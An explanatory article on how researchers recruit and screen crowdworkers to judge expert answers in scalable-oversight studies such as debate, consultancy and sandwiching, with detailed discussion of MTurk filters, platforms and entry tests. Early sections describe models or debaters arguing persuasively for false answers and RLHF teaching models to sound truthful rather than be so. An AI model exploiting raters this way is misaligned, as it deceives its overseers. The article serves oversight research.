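# Recruiting and screening crowdworkers to judge expert-level answers: entry tests, calibration and time limits

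## Why researchers ask non-experts to judge expert answers

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems that outperform them at the task being supervised. Researchers test these methods with judges, people who must decide whether an answer is correct, or which of two answers is correct, but cannot settle the question unaided. Many judges are crowdworkers, whom researchers hire through online platforms for short paid tasks.

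In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers about long texts they had not read, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. One question was about what clearly showed the humbleness of Si Pond, a space pilot at the end of his career. The correct answer was his failure to realise that he would count as a celebrity at a bar called the Kudos Room, and the alternative was his quaint behaviour at the banquet where he received a gold watch. For each answer, a writer who knew the story supplied a short argument with genuine excerpts. The argument for the bar cited Si's surprise when a woman there recognised him, while the one for the banquet cited his indifference to the watch and his willingness to retire on little money. The judge had 90 seconds to choose, with the story on the screen.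 The argument for the banquet is plausible, and 90 seconds is too short to read the story and check it.

Researchers use this task to study a more general problem, in which a person must approve work they cannot check. People who train language models already face this problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people score or rank a model's outputs, and training steers the model toward outputs that would score well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this method teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. This can happen even if the model has no intention to deceive, as long as raters reward wrong answers.

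### The early case for experiments on people

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that researchers could study this predicament before models were good enough to create it. Their main example was debate, in which two experts or models argue for opposing answers before a judge. Each debater tries only to win, but the hope is that honesty wins anyway, because an opponent can expose a false claim and the judge can follow the explanation even without being able to come up with it. Language models in 2019 could not hold such a debate in ordinary English, so Irving and Askell proposed studying this machine learning question through a social science experiment, with people as both the debaters and the judge.

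Irving and Askell pictured debate as amplifying a judge's strengths or weaknesses. A strong judge reaches correct answers they could never have found alone, while a weak judge picks whichever debater best exploits the judge's biases. They suspected that a threshold of ability separates the two cases, though they called this only an intuition, and they did not know whether most people fall above or below it.

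Irving and Askell were therefore interested in selecting judges, and asked whether "superjudges" might exist. The analogy was with "superforecasters", amateurs whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found to predict world events better than their peers and many professionals. To find superjudges, a researcher could compare a candidate's verdicts with those of other judges, of people with more time to think, or of known experts. Ideally, such a filter would work without an independent source of truth, but a researcher would first need one to test whether the filter works. Irving and Askell thought it far from obvious that good filters exist.

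Irving and Askell's own trials were small and informal. In one, two debaters looked at a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see. One debater lied about it, and at the end each could reveal a single pixel. The honest debater usually won, but Irving and Askell distrusted the result because a judge could spoil the game by asking both debaters to quickly list details for 15 seconds, which is hard for a human liar but might not be for a machine. In another trial, on theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater could not tell what the judge was thinking and never corrected the mistake, so the experimenters let a judge ask questions in the next debate.

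### Three parties

Irving and Askell pointed out a problem with experiments of this kind. People want help from debate on questions where they have no other source of truth, but on those questions nobody can check whether the judge got the answer right. Experimenters avoid this problem by using questions whose answers they know but the judge does not.

Testing whether help lets non-experts judge expert answers requires three parties. The judge must be unable to settle the question without help, since otherwise a correct verdict would not be evidence that the help worked. A second party, either a model or a person, must know more than the judge, who would otherwise gain nothing by listening. This second party may be lying. A third party must supply a trusted answer key, which is used only after the judge has finished.

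In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed an experimental design that supplies all three. It is called sandwiching because the model is better at the task than the non-expert participants but worse than the experts, who supply the correct answers. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed the proposal and ran a first simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They illustrate it with Cotra's example, in which people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice. The model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, but also a good deal of outdated and debunked material.

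The strictest rule in the design is that the non-experts may not consult a clinician or the medical literature. They try one method after another until they are convinced that the model performs well, and the experts examine the result only after that. If it is poor, the researchers revise the method and start again. The goal is a method that non-experts can apply correctly the first time without an expert to catch their errors, because there may be no such expert for a sufficiently advanced system.

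Bowman and colleagues loosened the design for their own experiment. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an existing set of correct answers replaced live experts. The researchers also showed participants the right answer after each question so that they could learn which tactics worked, but acknowledged that this would be impossible when nobody knows the answer.

Bowman and colleagues also had trouble with their non-expert participants. They assigned a separate group of five people to each of two tasks, and in each group one person working alone beat the model's best score. They left these two people out of the results because the design assumes that participants lack something the model can provide. They conceded that this made it harder to observe cases where the model's help fails. Recruiters for such studies therefore need conscientious workers who cannot do the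 task on their own.

### Four ways to put a judge at a disadvantage

Researchers usually have to create the gap between the judge and the more knowledgeable party, and they have four main ways of doing it.

Researchers can limit how long a judge may spend with the evidence before answering. Bowman and colleagues gave judges five minutes for a question about a story that would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read.

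Researchers can hide the source text from the judges. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges never saw the story, only the debaters' arguments and short quotations that the software marked as verbatim. Each round could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story. The concealment worked, since in 91% of the debates the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

Researchers can choose a subject that the judge does not know. For a second task, Bowman and colleagues used questions from MMLU, which come largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. They barred participants from searching the web.

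Researchers can also use a model that is more capable than the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo argue before weaker models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, which judged in place of a person. This example is less clear-cut than the others because the weaker models were also denied the story. Khan and colleagues themselves describe the gap in their set-up as one of access to information only, so their study does not isolate the effect of a difference in reasoning ability.

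Time limits and hidden texts are practical because the researcher can remove them. A worker who gets the whole story and an hour to read it becomes expert enough to help write the answer key, whereas an answer key for questions in physics or law needs specialists. Parrish and colleagues write that people cannot easily check answers about dense technical text or about long text that merely takes a while to read, and they chose long text as their case study. Most later studies of debate with human judges made the same choice. Whether hiding a story from the judge resembles the advantage that a future system would have over its supervisors is a separate question.

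### Debate and consultancy

Researchers' debates differ in how much the two sides interact. In the study by Parrish and colleagues, each writer produced one argument without answering the other's. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the exchange continued until the judge ended it. The judge first stated how likely each answer seemed, and then both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. In each later round, the judge commented or asked questions and each debater replied. Speeches were limited to 750 characters, of which at most 250 could be quotation. The judge saw the two speeches of a round only once both were in, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write and the delay could reveal who was lying.

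To find out what the opponent contributes to a debate, Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert or model argues to a judge for an assigned answer. The answer is assigned at random, so the consultant argues for the wrong one half the time, and the judge knows only that this may be happening. A consultant gets twice the space of a debater, so each round contains the same amount of argument. Michael and colleagues intend consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a single rater also faces a single source that the rater cannot trust. An ordinary assistant may well be right more than half the time and does not set out to defend an error, so any advantage debate shows over consultancy is an advantage over a deliberately worse adviser.

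### The QuALITY dataset

All four of these experimental studies took their stories and questions from *QuALITY*, a dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built to test how well language models understand long documents. It contains 6,737 four-option multiple-choice questions about 381 texts, most of them science fiction from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books. The texts average 5,159 tokens (words and punctuation marks). Freelance writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, read each text in full and wrote the questions.

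Crowdworkers produced the answer key. For each question, three or five of them read the whole text with no time limit, chose an answer, and said whether the question was clear and had a single best answer. Pang and colleagues took the majority choice as correct, counting the question writer's own answer as a vote. They dropped any question that had no majority or that most readers found ambiguous, which left 88.4% of the questions. Other workers tried each question with only 45 seconds of access to the text. The questions that most of these workers got wrong, almost exactly half of the total, form the QuALITY-HARD subset. Michael, Khan and their colleagues took the questions for their debate studies from this subset.

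The dataset suits judging experiments because its stories are invented and mostly obscure, so judges can rarely answer from general knowledge. The full-text readers also marked the most tempting wrong option, which researchers can pair with the correct answer when they want two candidates. Quotations can be checked against the story, so a judge who doesn't know the people arguing still has some firm evidence. Irving and Askell had listed a known true answer, plausible wrong answers and some checkable facts among the requirements for a good debate task.

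QuALITY's answer key is good but not perfect. When Pang and colleagues had three new readers answer a sample of the questions, the majority agreed with the key on 93.5% of them, but on only 89.1% of the hard ones. *L-Eval* (2023), a later test suite for language models, took 202 QuALITY questions and corrected or deleted some that contained annotation errors. To guard against such errors, Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every full-text reader had answered correctly. However, this leaves questions with unusually clear answers, and real supervision will involve less clear ones.

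A second weakness is that many questions depend on only a small part of the story. *L-Eval* found that a reader can solve most QuALITY questions from extracted paragraphs. The ratings that Pang and colleagues collected are consistent with this. For hard questions, readers said 81.3% of the time that an answer needed at least a long paragraph or two of context, but only 26.1% of the time that it needed a third of the text or more. In many cases, then, the judge is missing a passage, and a well-chosen quotation may supply much of it. For this reason, Michael and colleagues excluded questions that readers thought could be answered from a sentence or two.

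### From hiring to scoring

Once researchers have questions and an answer key, they recruit judges through an open marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, through a firm that supplies vetted workers, or from people they already know. Michael and colleagues used 19 university employees, mostly student debaters, instead of crowdworkers. Many studies then set an entry test that workers must pass before judging, and some add a period of practice. Khan and colleagues began with 30 people and kept 21. During the study, workers earn a fixed rate, a bonus for correct answers, or both, and researchers include catch trials, which look like the other items but which any attentive worker can answer. The judge reads the evidence within the judging window, chooses an answer, and often states how confident they are. Several judges may answer the same question; Parrish and colleagues used three per question.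 The researchers then combine the judges' answers and compare the result with the key.

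## Where judges are recruited

Amazon Mechanical Turk, or MTurk, was an online marketplace for short paid tasks that ran from 2005 until Amazon shut it down on 30 September 2026. It was one of the most popular sources of participants for online research, and most of the evidence on how to choose crowdworkers comes from it. Interpreting or repeating an older study therefore requires knowing how the platform worked and how reliable its workers were.

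### How Mechanical Turk worked

A researcher, whom Amazon called a requester, posted small, self-contained tasks, set a payment, and chose how many workers should complete each one. In a judging study, a task might be one question with two candidate answers and some evidence. Workers browsed the listings and chose tasks they were eligible for, so the researcher did not normally pick individual workers.

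After a worker submitted a task, the requester could approve or reject it. If the requester did nothing before a deadline, the system approved it automatically. Workers were paid only for approved tasks, and a rejection also lowered the worker's approval rate, the share of their submissions that requesters had approved. Requesters could also pay bonuses, for example for correct answers. According to Amazon's *Pricing*, the fee was 20% of payments and bonuses, plus another 20% of the payment when ten or more workers did the same task. With both fees, a $1 payment cost the researcher $1.40.

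Under Amazon's *Participation Agreement*, the company took no responsibility for screening workers. Instead, it offered requesters "qualifications", conditions that a worker had to meet before accepting a task. The automatic ones, listed in Amazon's *QualificationRequirement*, included the worker's approval rate, number of approved tasks and location. Another, called Masters, admitted only workers whom Amazon had selected for superior performance over thousands of tasks. Requesters could also create their own qualifications, so a researcher could set an entry test.

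### What an approval filter selects for

A researcher might admit only MTurk workers with an approval rate of at least 98% and at least 5,000 completed tasks. The task minimum is needed because Amazon displayed a 100% approval rate for anyone who had submitted fewer than 100 tasks, so a threshold on the rate alone let in every new account. A worker who only just meets both conditions has had 5,000 tasks approved and about 100 rejected. The filter therefore selects people who have done a lot of work on MTurk and have seldom had it rejected.

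A worker who tried hard could often be wrong and still have nearly all their work approved. In *Approving and rejecting work*, Amazon advised requesters to reject only work that clearly showed no effort, and not to penalise honest mistakes. Requesters also had a selfish reason to approve work, because workers guarded their ratings and avoided anyone with a reputation for unfair rejections. And a requester who does not already know the right answer may be unable to spot a wrong one.

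Approval rates could also fall through no fault of the worker. The workers' advocacy group Turkopticon reports in *On the AI insights Issue, We're not Able to Make any Retroactive Changes* that a requester named AI Insights posted well over 70,000 tasks at one cent each in August 2022 and rejected every submission. Some workers had done hundreds of these tasks. A worker with 5,000 approved tasks and no earlier rejections would have dropped to an approval rate of about 94% after 300 such rejections, and the filter would then have excluded them.

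A more serious problem for judging studies is that the filter doesn't measure whether workers can follow a long argument, whether they can resist a persuasive wrong one, or what they already know. Sandwiching requires participants who lack the experts' knowledge, and on an anonymous platform researchers mostly have to take workers' word that they lack it. Workers surveyed for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) said they frequently lied on demographic questions. Even the location filter relied on the mailing address the worker had given Amazon.

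### How well the filters worked

Early evidence supported reputation filters. *Reputation as a sufficient condition for data quality on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Peer, Vosgerau and Acquisti, 2014) compared workers whose approval rates were above 95% with those below that level. The high-reputation workers rarely failed attention checks and gave better data. Attention checks improved the data only among low-reputation workers, and only in some cases. In a second experiment, the best data came from high-reputation workers who had also completed many tasks. Peer and colleagues concluded that researchers could filter by reputation instead of using attention checks, which may bias a sample when researchers discard those who fail.

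A decade later, the same filter had almost no effect. Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, recruited 1,331 American workers between May and September 2024. They compared workers admitted without any requirement, workers with an approval rate of at least 95%, and Masters. Everyone filled in a short questionnaire, about mobile phone use in the main experiment and about boredom in the replication. It included five catch trials: two simple sums, two statements that any attentive person would agree with, such as that a runner who finishes a marathon in extreme heat is likely to be tired, and one that such a person would reject, that someone diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad.

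In the main experiment, fewer than 20% of the 305 unfiltered workers passed all five, and the result was similar for the 296 workers with a 95% approval rate. At least 90% of the 59 Masters passed. Shimoni and Axelrod also asked every question twice in different words and correlated each person's two sets of answers. The average correlation was about 0.7 for Masters and 0.11 for unfiltered workers, and the 95% threshold made no significant difference. The replication had broadly similar results.

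This is probably because nearly everyone had come to pass the filter. Shimoni and Axelrod cite work from 2019 in which almost all workers recruited without restrictions already had an approval rate of at least 95%, possibly because requesters rarely rejected anything. Data quality was still high in both groups then, so the filter's weakness did little harm. Once careless workers became common, the filter could not keep them out. Shimoni and Axelrod found 110 psychology papers from 2024 that used MTurk. Almost a quarter still set a threshold at or just above 95%, two-thirds did not restrict recruitment to qualified workers at all, and only one required Masters.

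Shimoni and Axelrod did not test a filter as strict as 98% approval and 5,000 tasks, and they allow that a higher threshold with a minimum number of tasks might have worked better. The Masters who reported their approval rates averaged 99.67%. But *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk* (Kay, 2025) gives reason for doubt. In November 2024, Kay recruited 600 workers with more than 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%, and compared them with 400 unfiltered workers. He gave both groups 27 pairs of statements with opposite meanings, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who read the statements should tend to agree with one and disagree with the other. In both samples, 26 of the 27 pairs had a significant positive correlation, so workers who agreed with a statement also tended to agree with its opposite.

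Kay then applied three common checks for careless answering, which removed 47% of the unfiltered workers but 61% of those with good records. This suggests that many experienced workers had long been answering carelessly without having their work rejected. Among the workers who passed, 18 pairs were still positively correlated in the unfiltered sample and 7 in the filtered one.

*Using a standardized sound set to help characterize misophonia*, a study of people's aversion to certain sounds, used a stricter filter. It required at least 1,000 completed tasks and a 99% approval rate, yet kept only 377 of 2,550 recruits. This is weak evidence about carelessness, because those excluded also include people who lacked suitable audio equipment, did not meet the study's criteria, or dropped out. It does show that a strict filter does not guarantee a usable sample.

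Some researchers think the criticism of MTurk went too far. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The burden for high-quality online data collection lies with researchers*, argue that using the platform well took specific expertise and that researchers were responsible for getting good data. Their argument holds for the most alarming figures. Webb and Tangney reported in 2022 that only a few per cent of their MTurk respondents were usable, but as Sulik objected in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, they had skipped basic quality checks before working with the data and counted people who never finished the study. The results from Kay and from Shimoni and Axelrod are harder to dismiss on these grounds, because both used the filters and checks that an ordinary researcher would use. The success of the Masters partly supports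 Cuskley and Sulik, because researchers who knew how to reach good workers could still find them on the platform in 2024.

Masters also had drawbacks. Shimoni and Axelrod recruited 161 of them and did not know how many more there were. Masters had taken part in a great many studies and may have learned from them what researchers tend to reward. The workers surveyed for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* considered the Masters qualification biased and largely ineffective. They could be right even if Masters were careful workers, because Amazon's undisclosed criteria may have shut out many others who were just as careful.

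All of this evidence comes from questionnaires, and judging an answer takes more effort than rating a statement about mobile phones. *Failure to Comprehend Determinism or Failure to Measure Comprehension* offers a closer comparison, since it tested whether people had understood a philosophical scenario. On two of the five comprehension questions, 19% to 25% of MTurk workers passed, compared with 73% to 80% of participants from Prolific, a rival platform. On the other three, the two groups did about equally well or equally badly.

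Careless workers can also hide the effect that a study is looking for. Someone who picks between two answers without reading anything is right half the time. If half the judges do this and the other half are right 80% of the time, the group is right 65% of the time. If an expert's argument then raises the attentive judges to 90%, the group rises only to 70%, and the study would report half of the real benefit. So when a study finds that some form of help makes no difference to judges, it matters a great deal whether they were paying attention.

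### The end of the platform

Amazon stopped accepting new customers for MTurk on 30 July 2026. In August, it announced that it would close the service "following an assessment", without further explanation, and it did so on 30 September. Kauffman (2026), who had worked on MTurk full time, reports in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that the platform once had more than 500,000 registered workers. In Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk*, Krista Pawloski, an organiser with Turkopticon, said the service was already in decline, as Amazon had put fewer resources into improving it while workers moved to its competitors.

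Researchers can no longer repeat an MTurk study with the same kind of participants, because approval rates, task counts and the Masters qualification existed only inside Amazon's system. A requirement such as "98% approval and 5,000 tasks" no longer identifies anyone. Researchers also can't invite former participants back through the site, so they can run follow-up studies only if they have another way to reach them. They can access their transaction histories until 28 January 2027, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026).

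The closure makes it even harder to recruit judges comparable to those in older studies. A researcher who exactly copied a 2014 recruitment procedure in 2024 would already have got a very different group of people. If judges do better when a study is repeated on another platform, the new workers may simply be more careful. The safest approach is to rerun every condition, including the one without expert help, and compare the benefit of the help between the new and old samples. Comparing the accuracy of judges who had help against a figure from an old MTurk study would mix up the effect of the method with that of the platform.

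### The alternatives

Prolific and CloudResearch Connect are the nearest replacements for MTurk. Both have a large pool of people who have signed up for paid studies, and both regularly screen them for careless answering. Upwork is a freelance marketplace where researchers read applicants' profiles and choose whom to hire. With a managed supplier such as Surge AI or Pareto, the researcher describes the work and the firm finds, checks and pays the workers. Universities can supply students who take part for course credit, or staff and students whom researchers hire directly.

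| Source of judges | Who vets them | What the researcher knows about them | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk (closed) | The researcher, except for Masters | Approval record and stated location | From $0.01 per task, plus a fee of 20% to 40% |
| Prolific | The platform | Mostly what members report about themselves | At least $8.00 an hour, plus a fee |
| CloudResearch Connect | The platform | Mostly what members report about themselves | At least $6.50 an hour, plus a fee |
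| Upwork | The researcher | A named person's profile and past work | A price agreed with each freelancer |
| Managed supplier | The supplier | Whatever the supplier discloses | A price agreed with the firm |
| University | The researcher | Enrolment or employment, sometimes personal acquaintance | Course credit or wages |

The minimum payments that Kay reported in 2025 make MTurk look far cheaper than it was, because a researcher who discards most of the answers has still paid for them. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, calculated the cost of each usable participant. They gave the same survey to about 500 people each from MTurk, Prolific and CloudResearch, and to somewhat larger samples of students at their university and of participants supplied by Qualtrics, a survey company. Workers on the first three platforms each received $0.96 and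 had to have completed at least 100 surveys with an approval rate of 95% or more.

Each participant who gave usable answers cost $1.90 on Prolific, $2.00 on CloudResearch, $4.36 on MTurk and $8.17 on Qualtrics. Platform fees explain only a little of the difference. Prolific charged 30% and MTurk 20%, so the average cost per participant, usable or not, was about $1.25 on Prolific and $1.15 on MTurk. This implies that about two-thirds of Prolific's participants gave usable answers, but only about a quarter of MTurk's. The students cost nothing, but they took the longest to recruit and were less likely to pass the checks than the Prolific and CloudResearch participants.

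Workers' self-reports were a poor guide to how well they would answer. In the study by Douglas and colleagues, 82% of the MTurk sample claimed at least a four-year degree, compared with 51% of the Prolific sample. Recruiting judges by reported education would therefore have favored MTurk, even though its workers gave worse answers.

The CloudResearch result needs some care, because Connect is a different service from the ones that Douglas and colleagues described, which included a tool for recruiting from MTurk. Hauser, Moss and colleagues (2022), several of whom worked for CloudResearch, explain in *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* that the company had assessed about 165,000 MTurk workers, approved about 100,000 and blocked the rest. Kay did test Connect, along with Prolific, using 100 people from each. If people are reading the questions,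 their answers to opposite statements should correlate negatively. Of Kay's 27 pairs of opposite statements, 21 had a significant negative correlation on Connect and 23 on Prolific. With samples this small, the difference between the two platforms means very little, and both are far from the MTurk result.

Independent comparisons are important because the companies have published competing claims. Douglas and colleagues report that a group including Prolific's chief executive ranked Prolific first, and CloudResearch's researchers replied that the group had switched off many of CloudResearch's quality filters. The Prolific group then added a second study with the filters on.

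Neither Kay nor Douglas and colleagues tested Upwork, Surge AI or Pareto, so a researcher cannot tell from their results whether these workers judge better than Prolific's. A freelancer with a public record or a firm that wants to keep a client has good reason to work carefully. However, if a firm selects workers by a private test and replaces those who do badly, the researchers may be unable to report how many people failed or what the successful ones had in common, which readers need to know. A researcher can reduce this problem by asking the supplier for this information and by giving every worker the study's own entry test.

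### A large anonymous pool or a small vetted one

Collecting judgments from a large pool is fast and makes the results less dependent on a few individuals. Kay notes that MTurk let researchers collect data in an afternoon that had previously taken several academic terms. But researchers learn little about each person, and long training is hard to justify for someone who may leave after a handful of questions.

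Small groups suit demanding tasks better. Michael and colleagues could ask their 19 university recruits to take part in long exchanges that few anonymous workers would have had a reason to finish. Using a small group has a financial cost, and it also makes estimates less precise. If judges' underlying accuracy varies with a standard deviation of *s*, the average over *J* judges, used as an estimate for the population they came from, has a standard error of at least *s*/√*J*, however many questions each judge answers. With *s* at 10 percentage points, the standard error is at least 2.2 points for 21 judges, the number that Khan and colleagues kept, and 0.7 points for 200. Researchers can avoid part of this error by having each judge work both with and without help, so that each serves as their own comparison.

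Vetting also changes which population the results describe. Irving and Askell hoped to find unusually good judges, and a small, carefully chosen group is the right one to study for that purpose. But a company that trains its models on ratings from thousands of hired workers cannot assume that those workers would perform like 20 hand-picked judges. To find out how reliable its raters are, it would have to test a sample of them, including the careless ones.

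## Entry tests and who passes them

Many researchers set an entry test because a worker's approval rate and self-described skills don't show whether they can judge answers. The gap between claimed and actual ability is easiest to see with technical skills. *Do you really code?* (Danilova, Naiakshina et al., 2021) describes an earlier survey of 129 people who said they could program. Only 33 of them could say that a few lines of simplified code would print "hello world" backwards.

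Danilova and colleagues wrote 16 screening questions and tried them on Clickworker, another crowdsourcing platform. Of the workers who claimed programming skill, 42% did not meet the researchers' criteria. One question asked workers which of several little-known programming languages they had used, and all but one of the languages were made up. Not everyone who failed was lying, since people who build spreadsheets or web pages may sincerely call that programming.

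Researchers who hire judges have to decide which skill to test, and they have made quite different choices.

### Reading short passages

In their study of debate about long stories, Parrish and colleagues tested whether workers could read carefully. They opened the test to MTurk workers with at least 98% approval and 5,000 tasks. Each worker read five passages of 105 to 184 words and answered two four-option questions about each, which took eight to ten minutes. Everyone received $2, and those who passed received another $1. Of the 400 workers tested, 249 passed by scoring above 90%, and 194 of those went on to judge. The payments totaled $1,049 before Amazon's fees, or about $5.40 per judge.

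Parrish and colleagues used a more demanding procedure to screen a smaller pilot group. This group's verdicts determined the argument writers' bonuses and helped the researchers choose a time limit. Pilot workers read a 3,500-word passage and answered 15 four-option questions about it, for $5 plus another $3 if they passed. Of 140 workers, 77 passed by scoring above 85%. They could then take a second test, which was the judging task itself with the timer running and more catch trials than usual. Sixty-eight completed at least 24 of these tasks. To qualify, they had to beat chance in at least two of the study's three conditions and get no more than one catch trial wrong. Fifty-seven qualified, and 55 took part.

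A worker could pass the main test by carefully reading about 150 words at a time, but the job was to find evidence in a whole story within 90 seconds. The pilot's second test was much closer to the job, but a worker who answers only a few questions in each condition can easily beat chance by luck. Someone who guesses on eight two-option questions gets at least five right 36% of the time. I expect the catch trial rule excluded more careless workers than the accuracy rule did.

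### What ten questions can detect

The main test had only ten questions, so luck strongly influenced who passed. Suppose a worker answers each question correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of getting all ten right is *p*¹⁰, and the chance of at least nine is *p*¹⁰ + 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*).

It is unclear which of these formulas applies. A score "above the threshold of 90%" on ten questions literally means ten correct answers, but a researcher might use the same words for a rule that accepts nine. The pilot test's 85% threshold on 15 questions requires 13 correct answers under either reading.

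| Worker's true accuracy | Passes if 9 of 10 suffice | Passes if all 10 are needed | Passes the pilot test (13 of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15% | 3% | 13% |
| 85% | 54% | 20% | 60% |
| 95% | 91% | 60% | 96% |

The actual pass rate of 62% is consistent with either rule. If all 400 workers had been equally able, it would imply a true accuracy of about 87% under the nine-answer rule and about 95% under the ten-answer rule. Both are believable for people reading short passages.

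Under either rule, the test is very good at keeping out people who do not read the questions. Someone picking at random among four options would get nine or more right about once in 34,000 attempts. The test is much worse at separating good readers from very good ones. If nine correct answers are enough, a worker with a true accuracy of 85% passes slightly more than half the time. If all ten are required, 40% of workers with a true accuracy of 95% fail.

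Suppose the applicants are split equally among the three accuracies in the table, so their average true accuracy is 83%. Under the nine-answer rule, 54% of them pass, and the average rises to 89%, though about one in eleven of those who pass still has a true accuracy of only 70%. Under the ten-answer rule, 27% pass and the average is 92%. Test scores overstate the accuracy of those who pass, because the test selects partly for good luck on the day. Under the nine-answer rule, their average score is 95%, six points above their true accuracy.

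A longer test would better separate accurate workers from less accurate ones. With 40 questions and a pass mark of 36, a worker with a true accuracy of 95% would pass 95% of the time, and one with 85% would pass only 26% of the time. At the pace of the original test, each applicant would need 32 to 40 minutes, and the researcher would have to pay for that time whether or not the applicant passed. All of these figures are somewhat optimistic, because Parrish and colleagues asked two questions about each passage, and a worker who misread a passage could easily miss both.

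### Training on easy questions, judging hard ones

Khan and colleagues spent two weeks on training and selection. Their 30 workers came from Pareto, which had already vetted them for fluent English and strong general reasoning, partly through referrals. The workers earned $35 an hour throughout. In the first week, each worker judged 24 practice questions, divided equally between debate and consultancy, each with and without the chance to question the models. After each answer, the worker saw whether it was correct. In the second week, they judged another 24 questions in the same four formats without being shown the correct answers.

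The practice questions were easy ones about articles from the magazine *Slate*, while the second week and the main study used hard questions about science-fiction stories. Khan and colleagues did this to imitate a situation in which supervisors have reliable answers to easy questions but not to the hard ones they need help with. In that situation, nobody could train judges by having them practise on hard questions with the answers shown.

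Practice on easy questions can teach a judge how the software marks verified quotations and that a consultant may be arguing for a false answer. If the wrong answer is usually implausible, practice might also teach the judge to trust whichever side sounds more sensible. This will fail on hard questions, where the wrong answer is the one that readers found most tempting. *Slate* articles are also about the real world, so judges could sometimes use general knowledge.

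All 30 workers went through the training, so we can't tell from the study how much it helped. Parrish and colleagues provide a rough comparison, because their judges saw the correct answer after every question in the study itself. Among workers who did at least 50 tasks in a condition, accuracy rose by only about four percentage points. A week of feedback on an easier task may therefore not help much either, although Khan's workers also had more time to study each argument.

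At the end of the second week, Khan and colleagues reduced the group from 30 to 21. They measured inter-rater agreement, here how often each worker's answers matched the group's consensus, and removed the bottom quarter. Selecting by accuracy on hard questions would again have used answers that a real supervisor lacks. They also read the explanations that workers had to write for their answers, graded each worker's set as high, medium or low, and removed everyone graded low.

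The agreement rule excluded a quarter of the 30 workers, which is seven or eight people, and nine left in total. The explanations can therefore have excluded only one or two more. Khan and colleagues graded the explanations on the quality of the writing, which is an imperfect guide to judgement because a person can reason well and write badly. A worker who often disagreed with the group had to leave, however convincing their explanations were.

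### Twelve workers out of 200

Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) used the strictest of these procedures in *A Needle in a Haystack* to find MTurk workers to evaluate document summaries. This task is easier than judging a debate in one respect, because nobody argues for a false answer. But the workers still have to read closely and apply a standard that experts might apply differently.

Zhang and colleagues admitted American workers with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. The entry test began with training, where workers studied definitions and examples of six qualities of a good summary, such as containing only information from the document and covering the most important information. Workers then had to explain the instructions in their own words, read three documents with one summary each, and say whether each summary had each quality. The researchers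 compared these ratings with their own. The last document also contained an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers.

Of the 200 workers who took the test, 62 failed the attention check. Only 8 matched the researchers on every rating, and another 18 made a single mistake. These 26 workers (13%) could go on to an endurance task of about an hour, in which they rated four summaries of each of ten documents for how well they captured the important information. Nineteen workers started it and 12 finished, 6% of the original 200. The procedure cost $514, or about $43 for each worker who passed. That is roughly eight times what Parrish and colleagues paid in their main test, though only Zhang's figure includes Amazon's fees.

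Workers passed the endurance task simply by finishing it, so it did not test accuracy. One of the 12 workers submitted most of their ratings in less time than a person would normally need to read the documents. The procedure rejected 94% of applicants, but it still seems to have admitted someone who wasn't reading. Excluding this worker raised agreement from 0.396 to 0.454 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

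Zhang and colleagues then gave the 12 workers a new task, comparing pairs of summaries and scoring how much of the information in one also appeared in the other. Eight finished it within a week, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.534. Alpha was 0.080 among 276 workers who had met only the approval and location requirements, and 0.513 among eight workers recruited through CloudResearch. Screening therefore greatly increased agreement, though the ready-made CloudResearch pool did almost as well.

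It is much less clear that the screened workers were right. Zhang and colleagues compared the workers' scores with experts' judgements on 50 randomly chosen items. The rank correlation was 0.03 for the screened workers and 0.08 for those from CloudResearch. The 95% confidence interval for the screened workers ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the result is compatible with anything from strong disagreement with the experts to fairly good agreement, and Zhang and colleagues drew no conclusion about the true figure. On the same items, GPT-4's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.83, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.96. This makes it harder to blame the workers' result on the experts alone, because the experts' judgements were consistent enough for GPT-4 to predict them.

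In an earlier version of the paper, also titled *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues (2022) described their workers' annotations as "high-quality" but warned that a shared bias could lead people to agree on incorrect answers. The published version includes the comparison with experts and calls the workers "high-agreement" instead. It also says the procedure does not guarantee correctness and suggests adding a check for correct answers.

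### Whether the test measures the skill the task needs

Zhang's workers had to match expert ratings to pass, so their later results raise the possibility that doing well on an entry test does not carry over even to a closely related task. A proper check would compare each worker's test score with their accuracy in the study. Parrish and colleagues did not report this comparison, but they reported how well a worker's accuracy in one condition of the judging task predicted their accuracy in another.

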